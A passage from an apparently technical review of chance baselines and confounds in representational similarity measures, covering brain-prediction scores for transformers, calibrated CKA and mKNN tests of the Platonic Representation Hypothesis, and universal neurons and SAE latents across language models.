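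The best model was GPT2-XL, a transformer trained to predict the next word. It reached nearly 100% of the ceiling on the first two datasets and 32% on the stories. With random weights, the same architecture averaged about 51% of the ceiling across the three datasets. Training raised scores by 53% on average across models, but on the electrode and story data it sometimes made no difference or lowered them. Models that scored well untrained also tended to score well after training (correlation 0.74).

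Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that architecture contributes substantially to the match with brain activity. They compared training to learning during a lifetime and engineers' selection of good architectures to evolution. More speculatively, they suggested that a random transformer averages word representations over several scales, which might resemble the way people take in the gist of a text.

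The study also tested a random embedding, which gives each word a fixed random vector regardless of context. It was as wide as GPT2-XL but predicted less than 15% on average, so a large number of features is not enough for good prediction. But the embedding also does not encode a word's position or the preceding sentences, so this control removes some very simple information along with the architecture.

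AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-Like Language Processing via a Shallow Untrained Multihead Attention Network*, examined which parts of the architecture matter. They built up an untrained transformer block piece by piece and selected the 4,096 units that best distinguished sentences from made-up words. The vector for the last token (a word or part of a word) alone scored close to zero. Adding attention and using more attention heads, which mix the tokens in different ways, both raised the score considerably. Applying the same attention step twice and using a tokeniser that splits rare words into more pieces raised it further. The resulting network, SUMA, has little more than attention and normalisation.

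Much of the gain from the first of these steps seems to have come from using more of the sentence than its last token. Every sentence in Pereira2018 ends in a full stop, so the last token's vector is the same for all of them and cannot predict any differences between them. A plain average of all the tokens scored almost as well as attention.

AlKhamissi and colleagues used Schrimpf and colleagues' three datasets to design SUMA, then tested it on two more. Wehbe2014 contains fMRI recordings of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*, and Tuckute2024 contains responses to 1,000 varied six-word sentences. The correlations, before division by the ceiling, were:

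| Model | Pereira2018 | Fedorenko2016 | Blank2014 | Wehbe2014 | Tuckute2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, trained | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| GPT2-XL, untrained | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, trained | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, untrained | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| SUMA, untrained | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.28 and 0.34 (two experiments) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

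SUMA beats both trained models on four of the five datasets. On Blank2014, its score is almost three times the ceiling. AlKhamissi and colleagues suspect that the ceilings are too low, because they come from predicting one noisy recording from others. Low ceilings are probably part of the explanation, but they don't account for why a trained LLaMA scores 0.01 on the same stories and an untrained one 0.24.

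Similarly, AlKhamissi and colleagues cite *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo* (2024), by Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner, as evidence that untrained convolutional networks can closely match recordings from the visual system. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) used RSA to compare networks with human fMRI recordings. In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, an untrained network matched the recordings better than a conventionally trained one, and the advantage remained after controlling for differences in the networks' normalisation statistics. In IT, an area involved in recognising objects, the two networks' scores were indistinguishable.

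However, the untrained network's correlation in V1 was only 0.053, and effects this small are fragile. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (Leutenegger, 2026) reported that a single pass through the training data cut V1 alignment by 25–90%, but Leutenegger issued a correction three months later stating that the central finding was not supported.

### Shuffled splits

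Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the three datasets that Schrimpf and colleagues had used. They first objected that Schrimpf and colleagues had assigned individual samples to the training and test sets at random, so the regression could train on the first and third sentences of a passage and be tested on the second. Because brain recordings made close together in time are alike partly for reasons unrelated to the text, a model can score well on these shuffled splits just by representing neighbouring samples as similar.

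To measure the effect, they built a model that contains no language. They started with an n-by-n identity matrix, which gives each sample its own column, and blurred it within each passage so that neighbouring samples overlap. Samples from different passages have a dot product of zero. If a passage's other sentences are in the training set, ridge regression can predict the missing response from its neighbours, but if the whole passage is held out, every dot product with the training samples is zero and the model predicts nothing. A split that keeps passages, sentences or stories whole in this way is called contiguous.

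*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to more models and methods. With shuffled splits, trained GPT2-XL did not significantly outperform the blurred identity matrix on any of the three datasets. The matrix accounted for over 80% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in Pereira2018, over 50% in Fedorenko2016 and nearly all of it in Blank2014.

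The splits also change which models and layers look best. In Pereira2018, the early and late layers of GPT2-XL scored highest with shuffled splits, while the middle layers scored highest with contiguous splits. Schrimpf and colleagues' best-known result is that models that predict the next word better also predict brain activity better, but this relationship disappeared among models that use context.

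Hadidi and colleagues list AlKhamissi and colleagues' study among those that used shuffled splits. This could plausibly explain SUMA's score of 0.44 on the stories. For each two-second scan, SUMA received the text of the last 32 scans. Two consecutive scans therefore share 31 of their 32 segments of text, and a network that mostly averages its input will represent them almost identically. Extra attention mixes the input more and makes the representations of neighbouring scans even more alike, so its apparent benefit could have the same cause.

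### Sentence length and position

Contiguous splits remove this advantage, but untrained GPT2-XL still predicts some brain activity. Feghhi and colleagues tested whether two simple variables could explain the rest in Pereira2018: the number of words in a sentence and its position in the passage. They measured the overlap with

Ω = 1 − (R²_both − R²_simple) / R²_network

where R² is the share of variance that a regression explains in held-out data. If the simple variables explain 0.030, the network explains 0.020 and the two together explain 0.031, then Ω is 95%, because the network adds only 0.001 to what the simple variables already explain.

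For untrained GPT2-XL, Ω was 98.4% in one of the dataset's two experiments and 100% in the other. The network did not significantly improve the prediction at any recording site after correction for multiple tests. Hadidi and colleagues then found Ω values above 98% on all three datasets, using position and the number of words per sample. The value for Blank2014 means little because GPT2-XL's predictive performance there is close to zero with contiguous splits, and Ω divides by that performance.

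A network with random weights can encode both a sentence's length and its position in a passage. The non-linear function in GPT2-XL's first layer turns inputs that average zero into outputs with a small positive average, so summing over a sentence's tokens gives a total that grows with its length. GPT2-XL also adds a vector to each token that depends only on the token's position in the text. These vectors are random before training, but sentences at the same position in different passages get the same ones.

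Length and position account for much less of trained GPT2-XL's predictive performance, 39% and 61% in the two experiments. Adding a fixed vector for the meaning of each content word raised these shares to 81% and 90%. Training therefore improved predictions in Pereira2018, but most of the improvement seems to come from the meanings of individual words and little from how they combine.

### The reply and the best remaining evidence

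AlKhamissi and colleagues repeated the length-and-position test on Pereira2018 and found that length and position explained only a small part of the variance that their untrained models explained. Both results may be correct. With shuffled splits, an untrained network can benefit from the similarity of sentences within a passage. Length and position can't capture this similarity, because the third sentence of every passage has the same position. Their reply would be much stronger if the result also held with contiguous splits.

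They also gave the networks scrambled sentences and random tokens, which lowered the scores on some datasets. In Fedorenko2016, untrained models scored highly even on random sequences of the right length. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that most words in this dataset occur only once, so an untrained network can't distinguish the real sentences from random ones. The result also fits Feghhi and colleagues' finding that word position explains everything untrained GPT2-XL predicts there.

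Tuckute2024 avoids most of these problems. Its sentences all have six words, and none belongs to a passage. Each participant saw them in a different random order, and averaging across participants removes most of the similarity between neighbouring recordings. On this dataset, trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models scored between 0.29 and 0.37, and untrained ones between 0.13 and 0.23. SUMA scored 0.19, no better than an ordinary untrained GPT-2, so its advantage disappeared on the dataset where neighbouring samples and sentence length could help least.

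The untrained scores are still well above zero, which is perhaps the best remaining evidence for an architectural effect. But simple explanations need to be ruled out here too. The tokeniser splits rare words into more pieces, so six-word sentences still differ in their number of tokens, which partly reflects how familiar the words are. Random vectors also identify which words a sentence contains.

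The same dataset shows how much the choice of untrained baseline matters. Trained GPT2-XL and trained LLaMA-2-7B both score 0.34, but their chance-corrected scores differ, only because untrained GPT2-XL scores 0.23 and untrained LLaMA scores 0.13. With the ceiling of 0.56 as the maximum, the corrected score is (0.34 − 0.23)/(0.56 − 0.23) = 0.33 for GPT2-XL and (0.34 − 0.13)/(0.56 − 0.13) = 0.49 for LLaMA.

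### Separating an architectural prior from a confound

In Fedorenko2016, activity at many electrodes rises over the course of a sentence, apparently as its meaning builds up. Hadidi and colleagues therefore acknowledge that a position variable might capture real language processing. If it does, an untrained transformer that tracks position would match part of that processing, but so would a list of nine numbers encoding word position, which nobody would call a model of language comprehension. The network's score can support a claim about transformers only if the network predicts brain activity that such a list cannot.

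A convincing test would use contiguous splits and first enter length, position, token count and word frequency into the regression. It would then compare how much several untrained architectures of equal width and context each improve the prediction. If attention provides a useful prior, networks with more attention heads should still improve it more than a plain average of the tokens does, including on a dataset not used to design them. If the earlier scores came from confounds, the differences between architectures should mostly disappear.

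Existing studies each cover part of this. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared many untrained architectures, but apparently with shuffled splits. Hadidi and colleagues used contiguous splits and simple controls, but tested only one untrained network, GPT2-XL. Their result may not apply to SUMA, which has no position vectors. Among trained models, they found that GPT-style transformers did not consistently outperform recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) likewise found that trained models predicted brain activity in Mandarin, English and French listeners regardless of model architecture. If quite different architectures predict brain activity about equally well, a high score is weak evidence for any one of them.

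## The Platonic Representation Hypothesis tested against shuffled data

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) draws on agreement between quite different networks to propose that networks are converging on one representation, a statistical model of the world that produced their data, even when they are trained on different data, tasks and kinds of input. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know real objects only by their shadows. A photograph and a sentence can be two shadows of the same event, so a vision model and a language model that both learn enough about events should arrange them in the same way. Huh and colleagues expect larger models to come closer to this shared arrangement, because few representations suit many tasks at once and a larger model is more likely to find one of them.

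Huh and colleagues' main test used 1,024 Wikipedia images with their captions. A vision model processed the images and a language model processed the captions, so row i of one matrix represented an image and row i of the other represented its caption. They computed mKNN with k = 10 for every pair of layers and kept the highest score. Scores were higher for language models that were better at predicting text and for more capable vision models.

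The highest scores were only about 0.16. At that score, an image and its caption share an average of 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance, and the chance-corrected score is 0.15. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is strong or poor alignment. Their argument relies more on the upward trend than on the size of the scores, so a baseline that rises with model size could produce the same trend without any convergence. Larger models are usually wider and deeper, and Gröger and colleagues showed that width and depth can each raise a similarity score on their own.

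### Width

The pure-noise formula for CKA, d/(n + d), follows from the two n-by-n tables of dot products, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Here X and Y are independent standard Gaussian noise, both of width d. Each diagonal entry is the dot product of an input with itself, a sum of d squares, so it is about d. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of d products of unrelated numbers, so it averages 0 and has variance d.

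The numerator of CKA adds up KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ over all entries. The n diagonal terms contribute about d² each and the others average out, which leaves nd². The denominator, ‖K‖·‖L‖, is about nd² + n²d, because the off-diagonal entries do count once they are squared. Ignoring the small effect of centering,

CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (n + d)

As d grows, the diagonal dominates and both tables approach a multiple of the identity matrix, in which each input is similar only to itself. Two such tables match almost perfectly, whatever the inputs were. The models that Gröger and colleagues tested had widths from about a fifth of n to eight times n. Over that range, pure noise gives:

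| Width, with n = 1,024 | CKA | mKNN, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 192 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

If the two widths differ, the chance score is the geometric mean of the chance scores for each width. A vision model of width 1,024 would therefore score 0.50 against a language model of the same width and 0.67 against one of width 8,192, even if all the models produced only noise. The chance level of mKNN, k/(n − 1), is the same for both pairs.

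Width also inflates CKA when the representations are related. In one case that Gröger and colleagues considered, two representations share half of their variance. Their CKA is 0.25 with unlimited inputs, but it approaches 1 as the width grows if the number of inputs is fixed. To check this on real networks, they compared vision transformers from the same family, which differ mainly in width, on the same 1,024 images. The correction their method applied grew with the combined width of each pair, with a correlation of 0.88.

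For real activations, Shi and colleagues give an exact formula for the average CKA over all shufflings of the inputs: √(PR(X) · PR(Y)) / (n − 1). PR is the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², computed from the eigenvalues λ of each centered table. If k directions carry equal variance and the rest carry none, PR is k. Two layers of equal width can therefore have quite different baselines.

### Depth

Huh and colleagues reported the highest score among all layer pairs, and picking the highest raises the score by chance. Gröger and colleagues proved that the expected increase is at most proportional to σ√(log M), where σ measures the spread of the chance scores and M is the number of pairs. For independent, normally distributed scores, the expected maximum is about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean with 288 pairs and about 4 with 16,384 pairs, the number for two 128-layer networks. Neighbouring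 layers are similar, so the effective number of comparisons is smaller than M.

With 1,024 inputs, selecting the highest-scoring pair raises the chance score only slightly. If the inputs are treated as independent, the chance score of mKNN has a standard deviation of about 0.001, so the best of 16,384 pairs would score about 0.014 instead of 0.010. CKA's random fluctuations are similarly small.

Depth probably matters more for CKA because layers have different random baselines. A search through many layers is more likely to include one whose activations spread over many directions, and that layer can score highest just because its baseline is high.

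### The shuffling procedure

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by repeating the whole analysis on shuffled inputs. For a single pair of layers:

1. Compute the score with the correct pairing of inputs.
2. Put the rows of Y in random order and compute the score again. Do this K = 200 times.
3. Sort all 201 scores, including the original one, from lowest to highest. The critical value τ is the score at rank 191, which is 0.95 × 201 rounded up.
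4. Report (observed score − τ)/(maximum score − τ), or 0 if that is negative.

If the two representations are unrelated, the correct pairing is equivalent to a random one, so its score is equally likely to take any of the 201 ranks. It can exceed τ only if it ranks in the top ten, which happens at most 5% of the time. This argument doesn't depend on how the activations are distributed, so the procedure works for any similarity measure. In tests on noise, the critical value stabilized after about 50 shuffles and the calibrated score after 100 to 200.

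When the reported score is the maximum over layers, the second step repeats the full search, using the same random order for every layer of the second model. Shuffling each layer separately would break the similarity between neighbouring layers and create more independent chances for a high score than in the real search.

### The trend after calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated Huh and colleagues' test with 12 language models and 17 vision transformers, which makes 204 pairs, and the same number of images and captions. They ranked the language models by how well they predict text and correlated this ranking with the similarity scores:

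| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a Gaussian (RBF) kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Procrustes similarity (four vision models only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

CKA's correlation with capability fell by about half, while mKNN's barely fell. All 204 pairs still scored significantly above chance on both kinds of measure, so the images and captions have related representations even by CKA. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student. In a similar test on videos and their descriptions, the neighbour trend again held for large video models, but the CKA trend did not.

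They write that the global trend "largely disappears", which is a little strong for a correlation that is still 0.45. The precision of these correlations is also hard to judge because the 204 pairs reuse the same 12 language models.

Gröger and colleagues also argue that models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. Their evidence is that most pairs of models no longer scored significantly above chance on CKA with a very narrow Gaussian kernel. But the raw scores in that test were close to 1 because a narrow kernel makes each input similar only to itself. The resulting similarities contain very little information about distances, so the test could easily miss real agreement.

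*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested distances more directly on the same 204 pairs, with the same calibration. It gave each shared neighbour a weight that falls as the two models' rescaled distances diverge. At a moderate setting, where a 10% difference in distance cuts the weight to 0.39, the average score was 39% of its original value. Some drop is unavoidable with such weights, but the trend with capability also flattened as the weighting became stricter. This supports Gröger and colleagues' claim better than their own test does.

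### Debiased CKA

The derivation for noise suggests a simpler correction for CKA. The whole chance numerator, nd², comes from the diagonal, where each input meets itself, so a score that leaves out the diagonal should have no such bias. Debiased CKA does this. It replaces the numerator and both parts of the denominator with an unbiased estimate,

H(K, L) = [tr(KL) + (1ᵀK1)(1ᵀL1)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(1ᵀKL1)/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

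where K and L now have zeros on the diagonal and 1 is a vector of ones. The second and third terms do the centering. The score is H(K, L)/√(H(K, K) · H(L, L)). It can be slightly negative, and its average over all shufflings is exactly 0.

In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) compared ordinary and debiased CKA on random data. Ordinary CKA rose as features came to outnumber samples, while debiased CKA stayed near zero. They warn that the bias can mislead researchers who compare one brain region with every layer of a network, because the layer with the most features may appear the most brain-like.

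*The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) contains an example of the same bias. Adding random noise to a language model's representations, or shuffling their pairing with the other model's, raised ordinary CKA but not debiased CKA. Noise spreads the activations over more directions, which raises the chance level by more than the loss of real agreement lowers the score.

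Gröger and colleagues found in simulations that calibrated CKA and debiased CKA agreed closely. They tested another estimator, from *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025), which also corrects for having recorded only some of a system's features, as when electrodes reach a small share of a brain's neurons. Its scores varied widely around zero on unrelated data and stayed near their maximum on related data. However, the simulated features were independent of each other, so the simulation did not contain the problem this estimator is meant to solve.

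Debiasing takes much less computation than shuffling, but it works only for CKA and doesn't correct for a search over layers. With 1,024 inputs, the search hardly matters. By Shi and colleagues' formula, debiased CKA has a standard deviation of about √2/n, or 0.0014, under shuffling, so even a long search should raise the score by well under 0.02.

This makes one of Gröger and colleagues' results puzzling. They report that calibration lowered the correlation between debiased CKA and capability from 0.65 to −0.01, although there should have been almost nothing to subtract. Shi and colleagues calibrated debiased CKA in four families of language models, and its trend changed by at most 0.06 in each. The two groups define the trend differently, but such a small correction should hardly change it under either definition. Perhaps they also compute debiased CKA differently. Until someone explains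 the discrepancy, the −0.01 is weak evidence against global convergence.

### When calibration subtracts the wrong layer's baseline

Shi and colleagues found a more general problem with calibrating a maximum. Suppose a pair of models has only two candidate layer pairs:

| | Observed CKA | Shuffled CKA | Corrected on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer pair P | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Layer pair Q | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.02 |

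P has the highest observed score, 0.40, but Q has the highest shuffled score, 0.34. Calibrating the maximum therefore subtracts Q's baseline from P's score, giving (0.40 − 0.34)/(1 − 0.34) = 0.09. This is sound as a significance test, because a search over unrelated layers could have returned 0.34, but 0.09 is misleading as a measure of how similar the models are. If Q's baseline grows faster with model size than P's score does, the calibrated score can fall while the similarity at P increases.

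This can happen with ordinary CKA because its baseline differs between layers. All layers have the same mKNN baseline, so calibration can't reorder mKNN scores in this way. The contrast between the two measures in Gröger and colleagues' results could therefore come partly from the method. Shi and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the size of a language model and its best CKA score, averaged over vision models:

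| Family of language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The critical value followed the largest baseline in all four families. Calibration preserved the trend only in Pythia, where the observed scores grew faster than that baseline. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the network, the calibrated trend kept its original direction in every family. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

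The mismatch between layers can't be the whole explanation. Correcting each layer pair separately before taking the maximum avoids the mismatch, but the LLaMA-1 trend still reversed, to −0.88. Shi and colleagues had not predicted this reversal. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA also had only three models each, too few for any trend in them to be statistically significant.

The choice of preprocessing had an even larger effect. Transformers produce a few extremely large activations, which Huh and colleagues cut off at the 95th percentile. With that step, the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layer, after subtracting the shuffled average, were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mKNN. When Shi and colleagues only rescaled the activations to length 1, the trends were −1.00 and −0.92. In this model family, even the neighbour trend depends on how researchers treat extreme values.

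### Local and global neighbours

You and colleagues questioned whether the surviving agreement is only local. Unlike mKNN, CKA takes all the inputs into account and uses exact similarities. To separate these two differences, they compared minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree connects all n inputs with n − 1 links of the smallest possible total length, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. The score ignores exact distances, as mKNN does, but reflects how the whole set of inputs is connected. After calibration, the overlap between trees still increased with capability.

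But a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared, so the tree score mostly repeats mKNN with k = 1. This fits the rank correlation of 0.968 that You and colleagues found between tree overlap and mKNN across the 204 pairs. The remaining links, which join separate clusters, would be better evidence of global agreement. They matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this agreement grows with model size.

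The neighbour trend may also depend on the size of the test set. When Koepke and colleagues (2026) enlarged the Wikipedia set from 1,024 pairs to a million in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the neighbour overlap at k = 10 collapsed and its relationship with language performance weakened. They suggest that the shared structure is coarse, so different models group pictures of birds together but differ in which birds they place closest to each other.

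Part of the collapse follows from the definition of mKNN. The ten nearest neighbours among a million images are much closer than the ten nearest among a thousand, so with k fixed, matching neighbours is harder in a larger set. Shi and colleagues found the same fall on photographs from another dataset. As the number of images grew from 256 to 16,384, the typical score of a vision-language pair fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The chance score fell proportionally faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the ratio to chance rose from about 2 to 14 while the chance-corrected score fell from 0.054 to 0.008. When k grew in proportion to the number of images, scores stayed nearly constant. A claim about shared neighbours is therefore incomplete without the fraction of the data that counts as a neighbourhood.

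### Untrained networks can pass the shuffling test

Even a score that remains above zero after calibration may not come from learning, because two untrained networks that process the same inputs can also score far above the shuffled baseline.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, measured the untrained-model baseline for language models. They gave 800 questions from four benchmarks to 14 models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, then repeated the measurement with random weights. The untrained models were more alike than the trained ones:

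| Measure | Trained pairs | Untrained pairs | Corrected, with untrained pairs as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.612 | 0.864 | −1.85 |
| mKNN, k = 5 | 0.435 | 0.592 | −0.38 |

The shuffled baseline for mKNN here is 5/799, or 0.006. The trained models score 0.435, and correcting for this baseline only lowers that to 0.43, which looks like substantial convergence. Correcting for the untrained models instead gives −0.38. Both figures are right, but only the second concerns the effect of training.

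The CKA comparison is weaker evidence than the mKNN one. With 800 inputs and a width of 2,048, pure noise would score 0.72, and untrained activations may spread over more directions than trained ones. Usama and Chang also report that CKA for trained models varies widely by layer, from 0.875 in earlier layers to 0.274 in later ones. The untrained pairs also score higher than the trained pairs on mKNN, which does not have CKA's width effect.

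Untrained models may agree because the questions differ in wording, length and format. Benchmark format alone contributes little, since choosing neighbours at random from the correct benchmark would give an mKNN of only about 0.025. Shuffling questions only within their own benchmark, which Gröger and colleagues recommend for grouped data, would remove the effect of benchmark format but not the effect of wording.

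Usama and Chang conclude that language models start out similar and that training makes them diverge. Their figures support this for the models as a group, but don't show whether more capable models are more alike than less capable ones, as the Platonic hypothesis predicts. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a representation depends on the inputs as well as the model, so capability alone is unlikely to explain the alignment between models.

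Gröger and colleagues report one experiment with random networks in their appendices. They passed the same Gaussian inputs through two unrelated random networks. Ordinary CKA rose with width, while calibrated CKA stayed at zero. They read this as evidence that calibration also corrects for shared inputs.

That conclusion can't hold in general. For two random linear layers of width d and Gaussian inputs with p dimensions, the earlier calculation gives a chance-corrected CKA of about d/(d + p). This is near zero only if the inputs have far more dimensions than the layers have units. Gaussian inputs are also an easy case because, unlike photographs or sentences, they contain no groups of similar items.

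The problem is probably less severe for images and captions than for two language models that read the same text. Pixels and words have little in common, so an untrained vision model and an untrained language model should agree much less. They might still agree somewhat, for example if Wikipedia's maps look alike and their captions use the same few words. Huh and colleagues included one untrained network among the 78 in a separate comparison of vision models, and Gröger and colleagues included none in their 204 pairs. Attributing the neighbour trend to learning would require running untrained versions of the same models at every size and showing that the gap between trained and untrained pairs widens with capability.

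## Neurons and features matched between separately trained language models

CKA and mKNN compare whole layers, and rotating a layer's activations changes neither score. Some researchers claim more specifically that individual neurons or SAE latents recur in separately trained language models. If so, an explanation of a unit in one model may also hold for its counterparts in others. To test this, researchers search thousands of candidates for each unit's counterpart, and the search returns a best match even if no real counterpart exists.

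### The rotation baseline

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, studied five copies of GPT2-medium trained from different seeds. Each copy has 98,304 neurons, with 4,096 in each of its 24 layers. The researchers ran 100 million tokens of text through the models. For each neuron in the first copy, they calculated the correlation between its activations and those of every neuron in each other copy, and kept the highest.

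With 100 million tokens, sampling noise hardly affects these correlations. A shuffled baseline would be close to zero, and almost every neuron would beat it. But neurons with quite different roles can still correlate, for example because both are more active near the start of a text. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search on a rotated version of the other model:

1. Write one layer's activations as a matrix V, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token.
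2. Multiply V by a square matrix R of random Gaussian numbers. Each row of RV is a new unit, a random weighted sum of all the neurons in the layer.
3. Do this for every layer, which gives as many rotated units as there were neurons.
4. Find the rotated unit that correlates best with the original neuron.

The excess correlation of neuron i is the difference between the two best matches, averaged over the set M of other models:

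ϱᵢ = (1/|M|) Σ_m [ max_j ρ(vᵢ, vⱼ) − max_j ρ(vᵢ, (RV)ⱼ) ]

Here ρ is the correlation, vᵢ is the vector of neuron i's activations, and j runs over model m's neurons in the first term and its rotated units in the second.

This is a fair control because it keeps the text, the trained weights and the number of candidates the same. It also preserves the layer's information, since R is invertible and a linear classifier can extract anything from the rotated units that it could extract from the neurons. The rotation removes only the original axes, which are "privileged" because the network applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately. This can favor representing a meaningful quantity on a single neuron during training. If two models represent the same quantity on single neurons, those neurons will match better than the random mixtures do.

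A Gaussian matrix is only roughly a rotation, because it stretches some directions and nearly flattens others. This should make little difference, since each candidate is a single random direction and correlation doesn't depend on its length.

Two simplified cases show how the subtraction works. In the first, the other model's layer has 4,096 neurons that are unrelated to one another, and one of them is an exact copy of neuron i. In the second, no neuron is a copy of neuron i, but one signal shared by both models accounts for 30% of every neuron's variance.

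| Case | Best neuron | Best rotated unit | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Shared signal only | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.20 |

A random mixture contains very little of any one neuron, so it can't reproduce the copy. But some of the 4,096 mixtures happen to reinforce the shared signal and match neuron i better than any single neuron does. The baseline therefore removes similarity that is spread across a layer, which a shuffled baseline would leave in.

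### How many neurons pass

Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 neurons, or about 1.3%, meet this threshold. The share is 1.26% in Pythia-160M, which is from another model family, and 4.16% in GPT2-small. The researchers suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons, but size can't be the whole explanation because Pythia-160M has as many layers and neurons as GPT2-small.

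The universal neurons are usually inactive and occasionally very active, and most have a clear interpretation. Many respond to a single word or word fragment. Eighteen of the 26 letters have a universal neuron that responds to the letter and to tokens that start with it. The measure partly selects for neurons with rare spikes in activation, because a random mixture of many neurons has roughly bell-shaped activations and can't correlate strongly with such spikes. The neurons that aren't universal typically have bell-shaped activations, like the mixtures.

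Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no principle fixes the threshold at 0.5. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, applied the same baseline to five copies of GPT2-small at three points in training and tried three thresholds. The percentages of universal neurons were:

| Training steps | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58 | 4.74 | 2.00 |
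| 200,000 | 10.99 | 5.56 | 2.35 |
| 300,000 | 11.33 | 5.71 | 2.41 |

Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 cuts the share by almost four-fifths, so the percentage is hard to interpret without the threshold. Nandan and colleagues also describe how universal neurons emerge, but they take their first measurement a quarter of the way through training, when most of these neurons already exist. A measurement at step 0 would supply the untrained-model baseline.

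They also report that switching off all the universal neurons changes the model's predictions substantially, while switching off all the others changes them very little. The second result is hard to believe as described, because the others make up about 94% of the neurons.

A fixed threshold on a difference also treats neurons unequally. A neuron with a best match of 0.95 and a baseline of 0.50 fails with an excess of 0.45, while one with a best match of 0.65 and a baseline of 0.10 passes with an excess of 0.55. Correcting for chance reverses their order, giving scores of 0.90 and 0.61.

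The low share of universal neurons does not show that the models learned different things. If every layer of an exact copy of a model were rotated, its units would still carry the same information, but almost none would count as universal. Gurnee and colleagues conclude more narrowly that single neurons are the wrong unit of analysis for most of what a network does.

### Matching SAE latents

SAE latents match better across models than neurons do. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on two one-layer transformers that differed only in their seeds. The median latent had a correlation of 0.72 with its best match in the other model, compared with 0.46 for the median neuron.

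The neuron figure is the only comparison for the latents' 0.72, and it isn't a random baseline. Each transformer has 512 neurons, so the search for a matching latent has eight times as many candidates as the search for a matching neuron. Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a transformer with shuffled weights, but they used it to test whether the latents were interpretable, not to measure how well they matched across models.

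The rotation baseline is hard to apply to SAE latents. If a researcher rotates a model's activations and trains a new SAE on them, the SAE can learn a rotated encoder and decoder that give the same latent activations and the same loss as before. The control would then remove almost nothing. Mixing the latents themselves would destroy their sparsity, which makes the baseline too easy to beat.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared Pythia-160M with Mamba, a language model that uses a recurrent state instead of attention. For each Pythia latent, they found the Mamba latent with the most similar activations on a million tokens. They also made two easier comparisons to show how high the score could reasonably be:

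| Comparison | Mean best-match correlation |
|---|---|
| Pythia with Mamba | 0.74 |
| Pythia with another seed of Pythia | 0.76 |
| Two SAEs on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture therefore reduces similarity only slightly more than changing the seed does. The Mamba search had an advantage because Mamba has 24 layers to Pythia's 12, which gave it twice as many candidates.

These upper reference points don't show how much of the 0.74 comes from training. With 0.81 as the maximum, the corrected score would be 0.91 if untrained models scored 0, 0.77 if they scored 0.50, and 0.36 if they scored 0.70. The untrained score could be substantial, since Wang and colleagues found that the best-matched latents were mostly simple ones that respond to a single token, and Bricken and colleagues' SAE on shuffled weights also contained many such latents.

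### Random pairing and its selection problem

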